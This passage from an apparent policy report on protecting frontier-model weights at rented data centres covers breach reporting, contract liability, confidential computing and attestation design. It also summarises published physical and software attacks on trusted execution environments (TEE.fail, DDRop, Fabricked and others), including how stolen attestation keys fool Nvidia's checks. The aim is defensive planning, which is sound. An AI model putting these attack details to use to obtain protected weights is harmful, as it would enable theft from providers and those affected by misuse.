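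That is long enough for an intruder to steal a model. A device left in the hall that sends out 10 megabits per second would take 2.3 days to send the rounded copy of Heron described earlier. A provider told on Monday morning could shut down the servers before the copy was complete, but one told on Sunday would learn of the theft days after it had finished.

The landlord may at first report only that someone entered the hall. The Code also covers breaches that signatories suspect "with reasonable likelihood", and it defines exfiltration to include unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, even if nobody transfers them. A provider whose cabinets were left open should therefore not wait for proof that a copy of the weights left the building.

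The initial report has to include the dates of the incident, the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response, as far as the provider knows them. The provider updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. Most of the facts would come from the landlord's cameras and door records. If the cameras overwrite footage after seven days, Heron's provider has one day left to ask for it. The contracts should oblige the landlord and the operator to preserve records as soon as they suspect a break-in, as CoreWeave has promised OpenAI it will do with its own records.

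The landlord should also notify the provider directly, because each company in between adds delay. A guard firm with another 72-hour term would bring the total to nine days. The notice should go to someone who is on duty at the time, whereas CoreWeave's notices to OpenAI go to the account holder's email address, with a copy to a redacted recipient. At a secret site, the landlord may not know who the final customer is, but it can still call a number listed under a code name.

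### Why the chain can break

The landlord normally has a contract with the cloud company but not with the provider. If the landlord's guards let a thief in, the provider usually has to claim against the cloud company, which can then claim against the landlord. This is slow, and it may fail if the cloud company is insolvent. The provider also cannot require the landlord to let the provider's staff in to wipe the drives.

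The European Commission's 2021 standard contractual clauses for controllers and processors offer a remedy from data protection. They require each subcontract to let the controller end it and order the subcontractor to erase or return the data if the processor becomes insolvent or disappears. A provider could ask for the same right over model weights, along with a right to enter the data hall. At a site like Lake Mariner, where the landlord, the cloud company and the owner of the chips are separate companies, the provider would need these rights from each company that could end up in control of the machines.

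Even a successful claim may recover little. Suppose Heron cost $1 billion to train and the provider pays $240 million a year for the Texas cluster. If the contract caps the operator's liability at one year's fees, the provider would recover at most 24% of the training cost. A thief might also use the model to attack hospitals or banks, and the contract does not make either company pay for most of that harm. A cap that both companies consider fair can therefore leave the operator with too little reason to prevent a theft that could seriously harm others.

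If model weights were stolen from CoreWeave, the compensation OpenAI could recover could depend on how their contract classifies the breach. CoreWeave's liability is unlimited if it breaches confidentiality, but a redacted cap applies if it breaches the security standards, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A theft made possible by poor security could be either kind of breach. The contract treats some disclosures of customer data as breaches of confidentiality, which helps OpenAI. CoreWeave could reply that confidential information is what OpenAI discloses to it or what it observes, and that it was never supposed to see the weights. The classification also determines whether OpenAI could claim lost revenue, probably its largest loss, which it cannot claim for an ordinary breach of the security standards. A provider should state in the contract that weights are confidential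 information and that failing to guard them is a breach of confidentiality.

Customers struggle to negotiate better contract wording when computing power is scarce. A statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) describes growing demand across the industry and long lead times for large data centres. Until 2032, the deal reported there obliges Nvidia to buy capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use. An operator with a guaranteed buyer has less reason to accept an audit clause to keep a customer. Institude's *Navigating Supply-Change Security* suggests that the EU add mechanisms to address dominant suppliers, so the NIS2 rules probably don't solve this problem.

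Leaving a data centre contract is expensive even after the operator has breached it. OpenAI can end its contract with CoreWeave for a serious breach only if CoreWeave fails to fix the breach within a redacted period. OpenAI must then keep paying for the service during a transition, and cannot refuse the service to avoid the fees. A provider that has nowhere else to run its model will probably stay and negotiate.

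Audit rights can also go unused. A visit takes time, may annoy a supplier that the provider depends on, and can seem unnecessary when the operator has just sent a clean certificate. But a provider that never visits learns no more about the data hall than a customer without audit rights. The provider can make the first inspection a condition of moving the model weights in, and set dates for later inspections in the contract so that they don't depend on someone suspecting the operator.

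A provider that encrypts the weights and keeps the key can enforce the contract without going to court. It can withhold the key until the operator passes the inspection. If the operator later stops providing guards, the provider can shut down its servers and refuse to unlock the drives. It would still owe rent for the idle machines unless the contract suspends payment while the operator is in breach.

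## Using confidential computing to keep weights from the operator

Encrypting the drives leaves the weights readable in a running server's memory. Confidential computing aims to protect them there by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware. The Confidential Computing Consortium, a group of hardware and software companies, requires such an environment to give some assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter the data in use inside it, or alter the code (*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing*, 2023).

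### How much "as appropriate" requires

Point 5 of Appendix 4.2 sets the objective of preventing unauthorised access to the weights during use. The measure it lists is "implementing confidential computing as appropriate", using hardware-based, attested trusted execution environments. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running.

In the Code's glossary, the European Commission defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Confidential computing is unsuitable if the provider's chips don't support it, and unnecessary if other measures already keep the attackers in the Security Goal away from the weights in memory. A provider that runs its own host software in its own guarded hall can sometimes argue that it is unnecessary. A tenant of an ordinary cloud will struggle to argue this if its Goal covers technicians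 acting on orders, because those technicians control the host software.

The definition does not mention cost, although under one of the Code's recitals measures should be proportionate to the risk. Under another recital, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. A provider therefore cannot reject confidential computing just because its competitors do not use it.

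The provider still has to keep unauthorised people away from weights in use, because "as appropriate" qualifies the measure and not the objective. This applies even if the provider argues that skipping an inappropriate measure is no departure from the Code and so requires no alternative. It should explain in its Model Report how it protects the weights on ordinary servers. The staged introduction that Measure 6.2 allows could justify an ordinary server for an early, weak version of Heron, but not for the finished model just because the operator's new chips arrived late.

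### From encrypted file to running model

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out a design for serving a model in this way. The table applies the design to Heron on a rented server with Nvidia chips.

| Step | What happens | Who can unlock or read the weights | Whom the provider has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights arrive | The server copies the encrypted file from the operator's storage | Key service | Whoever runs the key service |
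| 2. Hardware measures software | The processor starts a protected virtual machine and computes hashes of its software, while the AI chip loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed | Key service | Intel or AMD, and Nvidia |
| 3. Hardware signs | The processor and the AI chip each sign a statement with a key that traces back to the maker | Key service | The same makers, to have kept their signing keys secret |
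| 4. Verifier checks | The verifier checks the signatures and compares the hashes with an approved list | Key service | Whoever runs the verifier and keeps the list |
| 5. Key service releases the key | The service encrypts the key so that only this protected environment can open it | Key service and protected environment | The key service, to release the key to nothing else |
| 6. Weights become readable | The serving program decrypts the weights in protected memory and sends them to the AI chip over an encrypted link | Key service, serving program and AI chip | Whoever wrote and built the program, and the chip makers |

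The operator's software carries the messages between the server and the key service, so step 5 needs a precaution. The protected environment creates a one-time key pair and puts the public key in the signed attestation. The key service encrypts its reply with that key, so the operator can pass the reply along but can't read it.

The signature in step 3 depends on a secret inside the chip. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) examined Nvidia's system from the outside. They describe an identity key that Nvidia burns into each chip during manufacture and that only one security unit on the chip can use. Because every chip has a different key, a provider could release weights only to chips on its register. But the signature does not prove where the chip is, because a genuine server would sign the same statement after someone moved it to another building.

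**Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe.** *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) argues that attestation alone cannot rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors. The hardware will attest to a serving program even if that program leaks the weights by writing them to a log. The provider therefore has to review the source code and verify that the program on the server was built from it.

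This matters most on a hosting platform, where the operator may want to build the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the provider and the operator jointly own the source code and use a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same code gets an identical file. Each company can then compile the code and compare the results. Without such a check, the provider would be approving the hash of a program whose contents only the operator knows.

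**The verifier's list needs upkeep.** Nvidia repaired some Hopper chips by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changed the measurements that attestation checks. These genuine chips could then fail the check with certain driver versions. An engineer whose server won't start may be tempted to loosen the rules, but a rule loosened for a harmless fault might also let through a machine that someone has tampered with. The provider also has to remove old versions of its own program from the list once it finds a flaw in them. Otherwise an attacker could start a flawed version, pass attestation and receive the key.

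### Where to put the key service

The easiest option is a key service that the operator already sells, since some of these services can check attestations automatically. As with stored weights, this is a poor choice if the Security Goal covers the operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that an outsider who took over the provider's administrator account could decrypt the weights by editing the access policy.

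The provider can instead run a key service on its own premises. The operator no longer controls the key, but the provider has to build the service securely, check attestations correctly and protect a connection over the internet. A mistake in checking the signature could let an attacker substitute a malicious program and still receive the key.

A stricter design creates the key inside the trusted execution environment and keeps it there. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require this. The design is awkward to run because some of these environments have no permanent storage and would lose the key in a restart.

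Running the key-release service on the provider's premises also gives Heron a list of readable copies of the weights, because every server needs the key to read them and the service logs each release. If 30 servers are running and a logged release matches none of their starts or restarts, someone has unlocked a copy that is missing from the register. The provider can also keep the service offline except when servers are due to start, which gives an attacker less time to request a key.

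### What current hardware covers

On the processor side, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt a whole virtual machine's memory with a key that the host software never receives. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, says confidential computing aims to remove the customer's need to trust the boot firmware, the host operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). The agency describes the protected area as covering only the main processor and its memory. A large model does most of its computing on AI chips, so those chips need their own protection.

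Nvidia introduced such protection with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The feature works only alongside a processor with TDX or AMD's SEV. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, recommend SEV-SNP, the newer version, because it also guards against tampering with memory. Nvidia's chips encrypt what passes between processor and AI chip. Protection of the other links varies:

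- **Several Hopper chips in one server.** Hopper has a separate mode for this called Protected PCIe, after the link between the processor and the AI chips. The name doesn't settle whether traffic between the AI chips is encrypted, so a provider should ask.
- **Several Blackwell chips in one server.** Blackwell chips, such as the B200, can also encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between AI chips.
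- **A whole rack.** In NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the company advertises protection at rack scale for Vera Rubin NVL72, its newest generation. This is the maker's claim and comes without a measured workload.
- **Separate machines.** On current B200 systems, confidential mode blocks direct transfers between AI chips in different machines. The data has to detour through both machines' processors.

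A provider also has to find an operator that rents out the protected version. According to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), Google Cloud's documentation required confidential virtual machines with H100s to use a machine type with a single chip. One H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Heron's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, so the model would need at least 13 H100s and could not run on that machine type. Six B200s, with 183 usable gigabytes each, could hold the weights, though a provider running a real service would want more memory for users' conversations.

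**The AI chip's own memory.** The H100 and B200 do not encrypt the memory packaged with the chip. Gu and colleagues explain that the weights have to be in plaintext there for the chip to compute with them. The chip relies on internal firewalls to block outside access to a protected region of this memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the weights as encrypted "in GPU memory", but it tests speed and takes the security as given, so Gu and colleagues are the better authority. One Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, differs in having separate memory chips outside its package, and Nvidia encrypts the traffic to them.

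A technician who controls the host software should therefore find only encrypted data on the links, but someone who could open the chip package and read the memory inside would find the provider's weights.

**Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.** It is unconfirmed whether these chips offer cloud customers an equivalent to Nvidia's confidential mode. This matters to Anthropic, which runs its models on both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite Nvidia's H100 as an example of an AI chip with built-in support for confidential computing. For chips without it, they describe attaching the chip to a protected environment on the CPU, so that only software inside that environment can use the chip. They warn that this is "not airtight", because data travels to the chip unencrypted.

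Even a full equivalent would probably still require trusting the operator, because Google and Amazon design these chips and also run the clouds that contain them. With an H100 in Google's cloud, Nvidia and Intel vouch for the hardware. With a TPU, the attestation would presumably trace back to Google, so a provider trying to keep the weights from Google would be relying on Google's signature.

### Measured slowdowns

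Wang and colleagues, who work at Mozilla's Anonym, compared an H100 on Google Cloud with and without confidential mode. Secure Boot, a check on start-up software, was off, so their results concern speed, not security. Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight B200s and an Intel processor. Their employer, Confidential.ai, may have a commercial interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they tested carefully, using the same machine and disks in each comparison and changing only the confidential mode.

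The table gives the loss in output for serving, measured in tokens (word fragments) per second, and the extra time per step for training.

| Hardware | Model and workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | 34 to 39% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% in the worst |
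| 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| 8 B200s | Training a 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| 8 B200s | Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 24% |
| 8 B200s | Training a 43-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model | 11% |

Wang and colleagues report larger losses for the H100, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the gap by the slower speed. Dividing by the normal speed, as Asad and Grunseid do, gives the 15% and 17% in the table. Users also waited 22% longer for the first token on the H100 with the smaller model and 28% longer with the larger one.

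The wide range on the B200 comes mostly from software. A model produces text one token at a time, and the processor can send the AI chip well over a hundred separate commands for each token. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 microseconds per command normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because the commands travel over an encrypted channel. In a test with 181 commands per token, confidential mode took 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the commands beforehand and sent them as one bundle, the penalty fell to 4%.

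The 34 to 39% loss has a related cause. Serving software normally copies each finished token back to the processor while the AI chip starts on the next, but in confidential mode the chip had to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker process and recovered almost all the lost speed. Wang and colleagues did not trace the causes of the H100's slowdown, so better software might reduce that too.

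Encryption between the AI chips is harder to avoid. It slowed the calculations that all the chips share by about a tenth. These calculations affect speed most when the model reads a user's question, so short answers have a larger percentage loss than long ones. Using fewer chips per copy of the model also reduces the slowdown. Four B200s produced 94% as much text as eight, with half the slowdown.

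For Heron, which runs on 30 servers in Ireland, a 3% loss means renting one more server to serve the same users, and a 39% loss would mean renting 20 more. Starting a server also takes longer because the link from the processor is encrypted. In one test, the encrypted link carried 3.5 gigabytes a second, down from 51.6. At those speeds, loading Heron onto eight chips in parallel would take about 36 seconds instead of 2.4, which hardly matters for a server that then runs for weeks.

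On recent Nvidia chips, lost performance is a weak reason to call confidential computing inappropriate for serving models. A provider that measures a one-third drop in performance has probably not adapted its software.

### Why training is harder to protect

When a model serves users, one copy often fits on a single server. The weights stay on that server's chips, and little besides text goes in and out. If one server fails attestation, the others keep running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to serving.

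Training a systemic-risk model takes thousands of chips, which have to exchange results at every step. Large clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA for this, which lets the network card read and write the AI chip's memory directly. Nvidia's confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so data has to go from the first chip to its processor, across the network to the second chip's processor, and then to the second chip. The encrypted path between each chip and its processor carried only about 10 gigabytes a second in most tests. A single processor core did the encryption for each chip, and adding more cores did not help.

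The training slowdowns in the table all come from one server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across multiple machines, so a provider cannot assume that a cluster of thousands of chips would slow by only 10 to 13%. The same problem applies to some serving systems, which process the prompt on one machine and generate the answer on another.

A newer standard, TDISP, would let the protected environment include devices such as AI chips and network cards directly. This could remove the detour, but only if the processor, the AI chip, the network card and any switch between them all support the standard. The B200 system that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet offer TDISP.

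Confidential computing also complicates the daily work of training. Researchers change training code often, and each new version needs a new approved hash. In confidential mode, Nvidia disables the profiling tools engineers use to find out why a run is slow, because they could leak protected data. And when thousands of chips run in sync, one that fails attestation can delay the rest.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention two ways to protect a model before it reaches the serving system. The provider can train it inside a trusted execution environment, or harden the training machines, encrypt the finished weights and then destroy the readable copies. Hardening is the realistic option today for Heron's Texas cluster. The provider would rent whole machines, run the host software itself and rely on cages and vetted technicians. Supermicro's *Secure AI* advertises "secure large-scale training and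 inference" on its Blackwell servers. A provider should ask Supermicro for a result measured on a cluster, including the traffic between machines.

### What vendors claim and what the threat models cover

In its threat model, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, the Confidential Computing Consortium aims to reduce the operator's access until it is "not an economically or logically viable attack". This is a weaker claim than the one it made to the British government, that confidential computing protects memory from the "cloud administrator".

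Whether an attack is worth the cost depends on what the attacker stands to gain. An operator's employee is unlikely to spend $1 million to read one company's payroll. In the earlier example, Heron cost $1 billion to train, so the same attack would be cheap for a rival or a foreign state. A safeguard that is adequate for most of a cloud's customers may be too weak for a model provider.

Nvidia's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, covers an attacker who controls the host's operating system, watches the link between processor and AI chip, replaces the chip's firmware or pulls the chip out of the machine. A technician acting on orders could do all of these. The threat model excludes opening the chip package to probe the memory inside, which would be difficult and might destroy the chip. It also excludes attempts to shut the service down, but these do not release any weights. Physical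 attacks on the processor's memory, such as TEE.fail, are a separate risk.

Outsiders also have trouble checking whether Nvidia's design matches this model, because most of the design is proprietary. Gu and colleagues had to work from patents, open parts of the driver and intercepted messages. The system encrypts the contents of commands but not all the information around them, such as the records that keep the queue of messages in order. Exposing those records is far from exposing the weights, but it shows that a system described as encrypted can leave some data unencrypted.

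Nvidia also advertises that customers can move any model into a protected environment "without code changes" and at near-normal speed. Asad and Grunseid ran unmodified software in confidential mode, but it lost more than a third of its speed in their tests on a single B200 running Qwen3-8B. With adapted software, they lost almost no speed. Their results therefore support each claim separately, but not both together.

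Amazon instead promises that it designed its AWS Nitro servers to give its own staff no means of accessing customers' data on them, and it repeats this promise in its service terms. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the claim. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that such restrictions are hard for outsiders to verify. The model provider also depends on AWS both to build the barrier and to keep its promise to stay out. That may be enough for a Security Goal that covers a technician acting alone, but it is weaker against executives who could order a change to the design.

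Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper describes a design and does not show that Anthropic serves Claude this way. It is unconfirmed whether any provider of a systemic-risk model had put its main service inside trusted execution environments by late 2026. A provider that does so should avoid writing in its Model Report that the operator "cannot access" the weights. It would be more accurate to list the protected chips and links, who runs the verifier and the key service, and which attacks the chip makers say they do not protect against.

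## What physical attacks on confidential computing have shown

Since 2025, researchers have defeated the memory encryption behind confidential computing with interposers, small circuit boards that sit between the processor and a memory module and can observe or disturb the traffic between them. The equipment is cheap, and the two most recent attacks work on fully patched servers. Rented sites are especially exposed because the attacks require physical access to the machine, which the operator's staff already have.

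### Four attacks and what they obtained

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program, whereas TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Target | Access needed | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | SGX on DDR4 | Direct access to the hardware | Up to $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
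| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR4 | Limited access to the motherboard | About $50 | Read and write access to memory that SGX protects |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 | Access to the hardware and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 | One brief visit and control of the host software | $159 in parts | On TDX, a victim's memory and forged attestations |

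WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue, reads memory traffic without changing it. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) describes how the team extracted cryptographic keys from that traffic. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also changes what the processor reads, by redirecting protected addresses to places the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the two teams' interposers between $50 and $1,000. Intel and AMD issued software fixes after BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the KU Leuven team, but according to KU Leuven, Battering RAM's interposer bypasses them.

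Both attacks need DDR4 memory, but within weeks *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that recent Intel and AMD server processors that use DDR5 are also vulnerable. The equipment cost less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000. On an Intel server that Intel's own check rated fully trusted and up to date, the researchers extracted the key that certifies the machine's attestations. AMD's newest processors hide encrypted memory from the host software to prevent similar attacks, but an interposer reads the memory traffic directly, and the researchers recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

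TEE.fail is passive, and its second-hand equipment could keep up only if the attacker slowed the server's memory, which an alert administrator might notice. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used a device that runs at full speed and drops selected writes to memory, so the processor goes on using old data. The attacker has to visit once to install it and can do the rest in software. On TDX, they switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and restored the original settings. The victim's attestation still looked normal. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

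### Why encrypted memory gave way

The attacks exploit the same weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the ciphertext (encrypted data) depends only on the data, its address in memory and a fixed encryption key. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times.

A program might store either "yes" or "no" at a fixed address. An observer who learns which ciphertext stands for "yes" can then read every later answer without breaking the encryption. Intel describes WireTap as building a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to values in this way. The method suits data with few possible values. It can also expose cryptographic keys, because software often processes a key in small pieces, each with few possible values.

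The second gap is that the processor cannot check whether encrypted data is current. If an attacker restores old ciphertext, or stops new ciphertext from arriving, the old data decrypts correctly and the processor detects no error. Battering RAM and DDRop both exploit the lack of this guarantee, which security engineers call freshness.

Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers varied the encryption on every write and resisted these attacks. But it protected little memory, and Intel discontinued it partly because it was slow. When Intel moved SGX to servers, it gave up the stronger guarantees to encrypt more memory, raising the amount from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, according to Chuang and colleagues. Intel has indicated that no update to current processors can change the encryption engine. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

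### How a stolen key defeats Nvidia's check

TEE.fail attacks the main processor, but breaking that processor's attestation also breaks the AI chip's, because Nvidia's confidential mode depends on a protected virtual machine on the processor. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the researchers on this dependence.

An attacker with a stolen Intel key can sign a statement that an ordinary, unprotected server is running approved software. Chuang and colleagues also found that they could present an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. They then ran two applications without protection, one of them a front end for a language model, and both passed Nvidia's check.

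In Heron's case, the key service would receive two valid signatures and an approved hash, and would release the key to a machine whose owner can read everything in its memory. The attacker would still need the encrypted weights, which are in the operator's storage. An insider who can copy them doesn't have to touch the server in Ireland, because the stolen attestation key could come from a server that an accomplice bought legally and attacked at home.

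A provider can block that version of the attack. The chip maker's certificate ties each attestation key to one processor's identity number, so Heron's key service can refuse every processor except the 30 or so on its list. This would block a forged statement signed with the accomplice's key, but not one signed with a key taken from a listed processor.

### What nobody has shown

The researchers tested their attacks on real applications. Besides the Nvidia examples, Chuang and colleagues obtained the master key of Secret, a blockchain network, and broke the guarantees of BuilderNet, a service that handles millions of dollars in Ethereum transactions each month. In both cases, the attacker would be someone who ran one of the network's own servers and had full control of it. None of the four attacks involved stealing a frontier model's weights from a working data centre.

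The attacker would also have to fit the device without a guard or colleague noticing, control the host software on the same machine, and get a very large file out. Listening devices like TEE.fail's are poorly suited to copying weights directly. Intel's servers need at least eight memory modules for TDX, and the researchers' equipment monitored one channel of one module. A file of half a trillion varied numbers is also hard to reconstruct from a dictionary, but the short key that decrypts the file is much more exposed.

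DDRop changes part of this assessment because it gave the researchers a virtual machine's memory in readable form. Heron's weights pass through protected processor memory on their way to the AI chips, so an attacker using DDRop at that moment might read them. Nobody has published a test of this with a large model. The attacks do not reach the memory inside Nvidia's chip package, where the weights stay while the model runs.

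The lack of a demonstrated theft is only mildly reassuring. In about a year, the attacks moved from old memory to current memory and from conspicuously slow equipment to a board that works at normal speed. DDRop's designs and code are also public, so the next attacker doesn't have to repeat the research. A provider whose Security Goal has to hold for several years should expect the remaining obstacles to shrink.

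### The chip makers' position

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results, but reply that physical attacks of this kind were never among the threats their products protect against. In its *TEE.fail* (2025) notice, Intel maintains that the research does not change its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD also says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. When DDRop appeared, both companies likewise said that such attacks were out of scope.

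In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Rob Stubbs, a commenter on his post, answers that the technology mainly protects data from malicious software on the same machine and proves which code is running. In his view, protecting a whole server against physical attack would require the tamper-proofing found in specialised security hardware.

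Stubbs describes the engineering more accurately, and the makers' technical documents did contain the exclusion. But Schneier's complaint is a fair criticism of how companies sell the product. A customer who hears that confidential computing protects data "even from the cloud provider" will assume this includes the provider's technicians. For a model provider, the technical documents matter more than the marketing. If its Security Goal covers technicians who can open a server, it cannot cite the chip maker in its Model Report for protection that the chip maker expressly excludes.

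The exclusion also makes a successful attestation less useful. When researchers find an ordinary software flaw, the maker issues an update, and the provider can use attestation to refuse servers that lack it. No update exists for these attacks, so even a fully updated server that passes attestation is still vulnerable.

**Later hardware.** TDX has an optional cryptographic integrity setting that is stronger than the default. It stops DDRop from tampering with another customer's virtual machine, but an attacker can still start a malicious virtual machine and forge the measurement that attestation reports. A provider should ask for the setting anyway, since it blocks the part of the attack that exposed a victim's memory. In late 2026 AMD announced adaptive chips with a sensor layer that detects tampering and stops the chip from starting. They are intended for uses such as defence systems and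 data-centre networking and are not server processors. Samples are due in the second half of 2027 (TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*). AMD cautions that the chips are not tamper-proof.

### Tying attestation to a known building

With no fix for the chips expected soon, researchers and vendors have turned to proving where a chip is. An interposer attack requires physical access to the machine, so a server in a well-guarded data centre is safer than an identical one in a garage, but ordinary attestation does not distinguish between them.

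Sakurai proposes that the organisation running a data centre read each processor's identity number and sign a certificate for it. The provider's verifier performs the normal attestation check and then compares the number in the attestation with the number in the certificate. In a prototype, the extra step took about five milliseconds. The organisation can revoke the certificate when it sells or scraps a server, which matters because an attacker could otherwise obtain a discarded processor whose certificate is still valid.

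Several other schemes work on the same principle:

- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let a machine's owner sign for it, but cover only Intel's processors.
- AMD can issue attestation keys that identify a registered cloud company. They work only with SEV-SNP.
- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Members witness a machine in person or use other evidence, and a majority has to approve each entry.
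- Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, link the processor's attestation to a separate security chip that the cloud company certifies.

Location checks may also help with a flaw in the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker could silently redirect a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. His team tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this redirection. Sakurai argues that checking the chip's owner would limit the damage, because the connection could then end only at a machine in a guarded building.

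All of this assumes that the people who guard the building are honest. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, reasoning that it would lose more in reputation and revenue by attacking its customers than it could gain. That reasoning is weaker for an operator that is training a rival model. A certificate from the operator also depends on the operator's honesty. Heron's provider would learn more by having its staff record the processor numbers when they inspect the hall.

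A signed number doesn't prove that a server has stayed in the same place, either. Fitting a device under a memory module normally requires switching the server off. After any shutdown that doesn't match an approved repair, Heron's key service could therefore withhold the key until someone has looked inside the server.

### Four adversaries at a rented site

The table compares how well confidential computing protects Heron's weights from four people who might want them. It assumes that the provider runs the key service itself and accepts only listed processors.

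| Adversary | What they control | What confidential computing achieves | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Host software, after breaking in from outside | Strong protection for weights in memory | A flaw in the processor's firmware, or a break-in at the provider's own key service |
| Rogue administrator | Host software and firmware, through a legitimate login | Strong protection while the firmware is sound | Software-only attacks on the processor |
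| Technician with physical access | The inside of the server, but no login | Stops someone who pulls out a drive or memory module | Help from an administrator, or one person holding both jobs |
| Operator's management | Software, hardware, guards and records | No dependable barrier, but a greater risk of exposure | An interposer attack during planned maintenance |

**The remote intruder** is the clearest case for confidential computing. An outsider who takes over the host software finds only ciphertext in a protected virtual machine's memory, and can't use any of the four interposers without access to the building.

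**The rogue administrator** has more time and more control over the machine's start-up, and two attacks disclosed in 2026 got past AMD's protection against this person. ETH Zurich's Fabricked attack let a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestations every time, without touching the hardware (Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). The researchers told AMD in August 2025 and disclosed the flaw in April 2026, and AMD has listed firmware updates for three generations of processors. In September, *Mior* (2026) achieved much the same result through the same part of the processor.

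*StackWarp*, another software attack, recovered a private key from a protected virtual machine on fully patched AMD processors through a feature that lets two programs share a processor core. A provider can ask the operator to switch that feature off. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), also a software attack, extracted the secret from which an older generation, EPYC Milan, derives its attestation keys. Even proof of an update may offer little assurance on those processors, and a cautious provider would leave them off its list. All four results concern AMD, but they do not establish that Intel's processors are safe from a malicious host.

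Many flaws of this kind can be repaired with updates, unlike the weakness that the interposers exploit. The operator installs those updates, so the provider has to insist on them.

TEE.fail and DDRop both require control of the server's software as well as access to its hardware. A technician who replaces failed parts usually has only hardware access, and so may be less dangerous than the headlines about $159 devices suggest. If the operator gives the two kinds of access to different people, neither can carry out these attacks alone. Many small sites have one night-shift engineer who does both jobs, so a provider should ask about the actual rota as well as the policy. A memory module tampered with before delivery would also make the technician's help unnecessary.

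**The operator's management** can order the administrator and the technician to cooperate. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that a government could compel the operator to give it access to the hardware. Confidential computing is therefore weakest against the party that holds the machine, which is also the party a tenant most wants to exclude.

Confidential computing still makes a difference when the attacker is an executive of the operator. Without it, the executive needs only one administrator to copy the memory with ordinary tools, and the theft may leave no trace outside the operator's own logs. With it, somebody has to open a particular server and fit a device that has no legitimate purpose. More people know about the plan, an inspector might find the device, and nobody can later pass it off as routine maintenance. The prospect of a criminal case might deter a company large enough to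 ignore the price of the parts.

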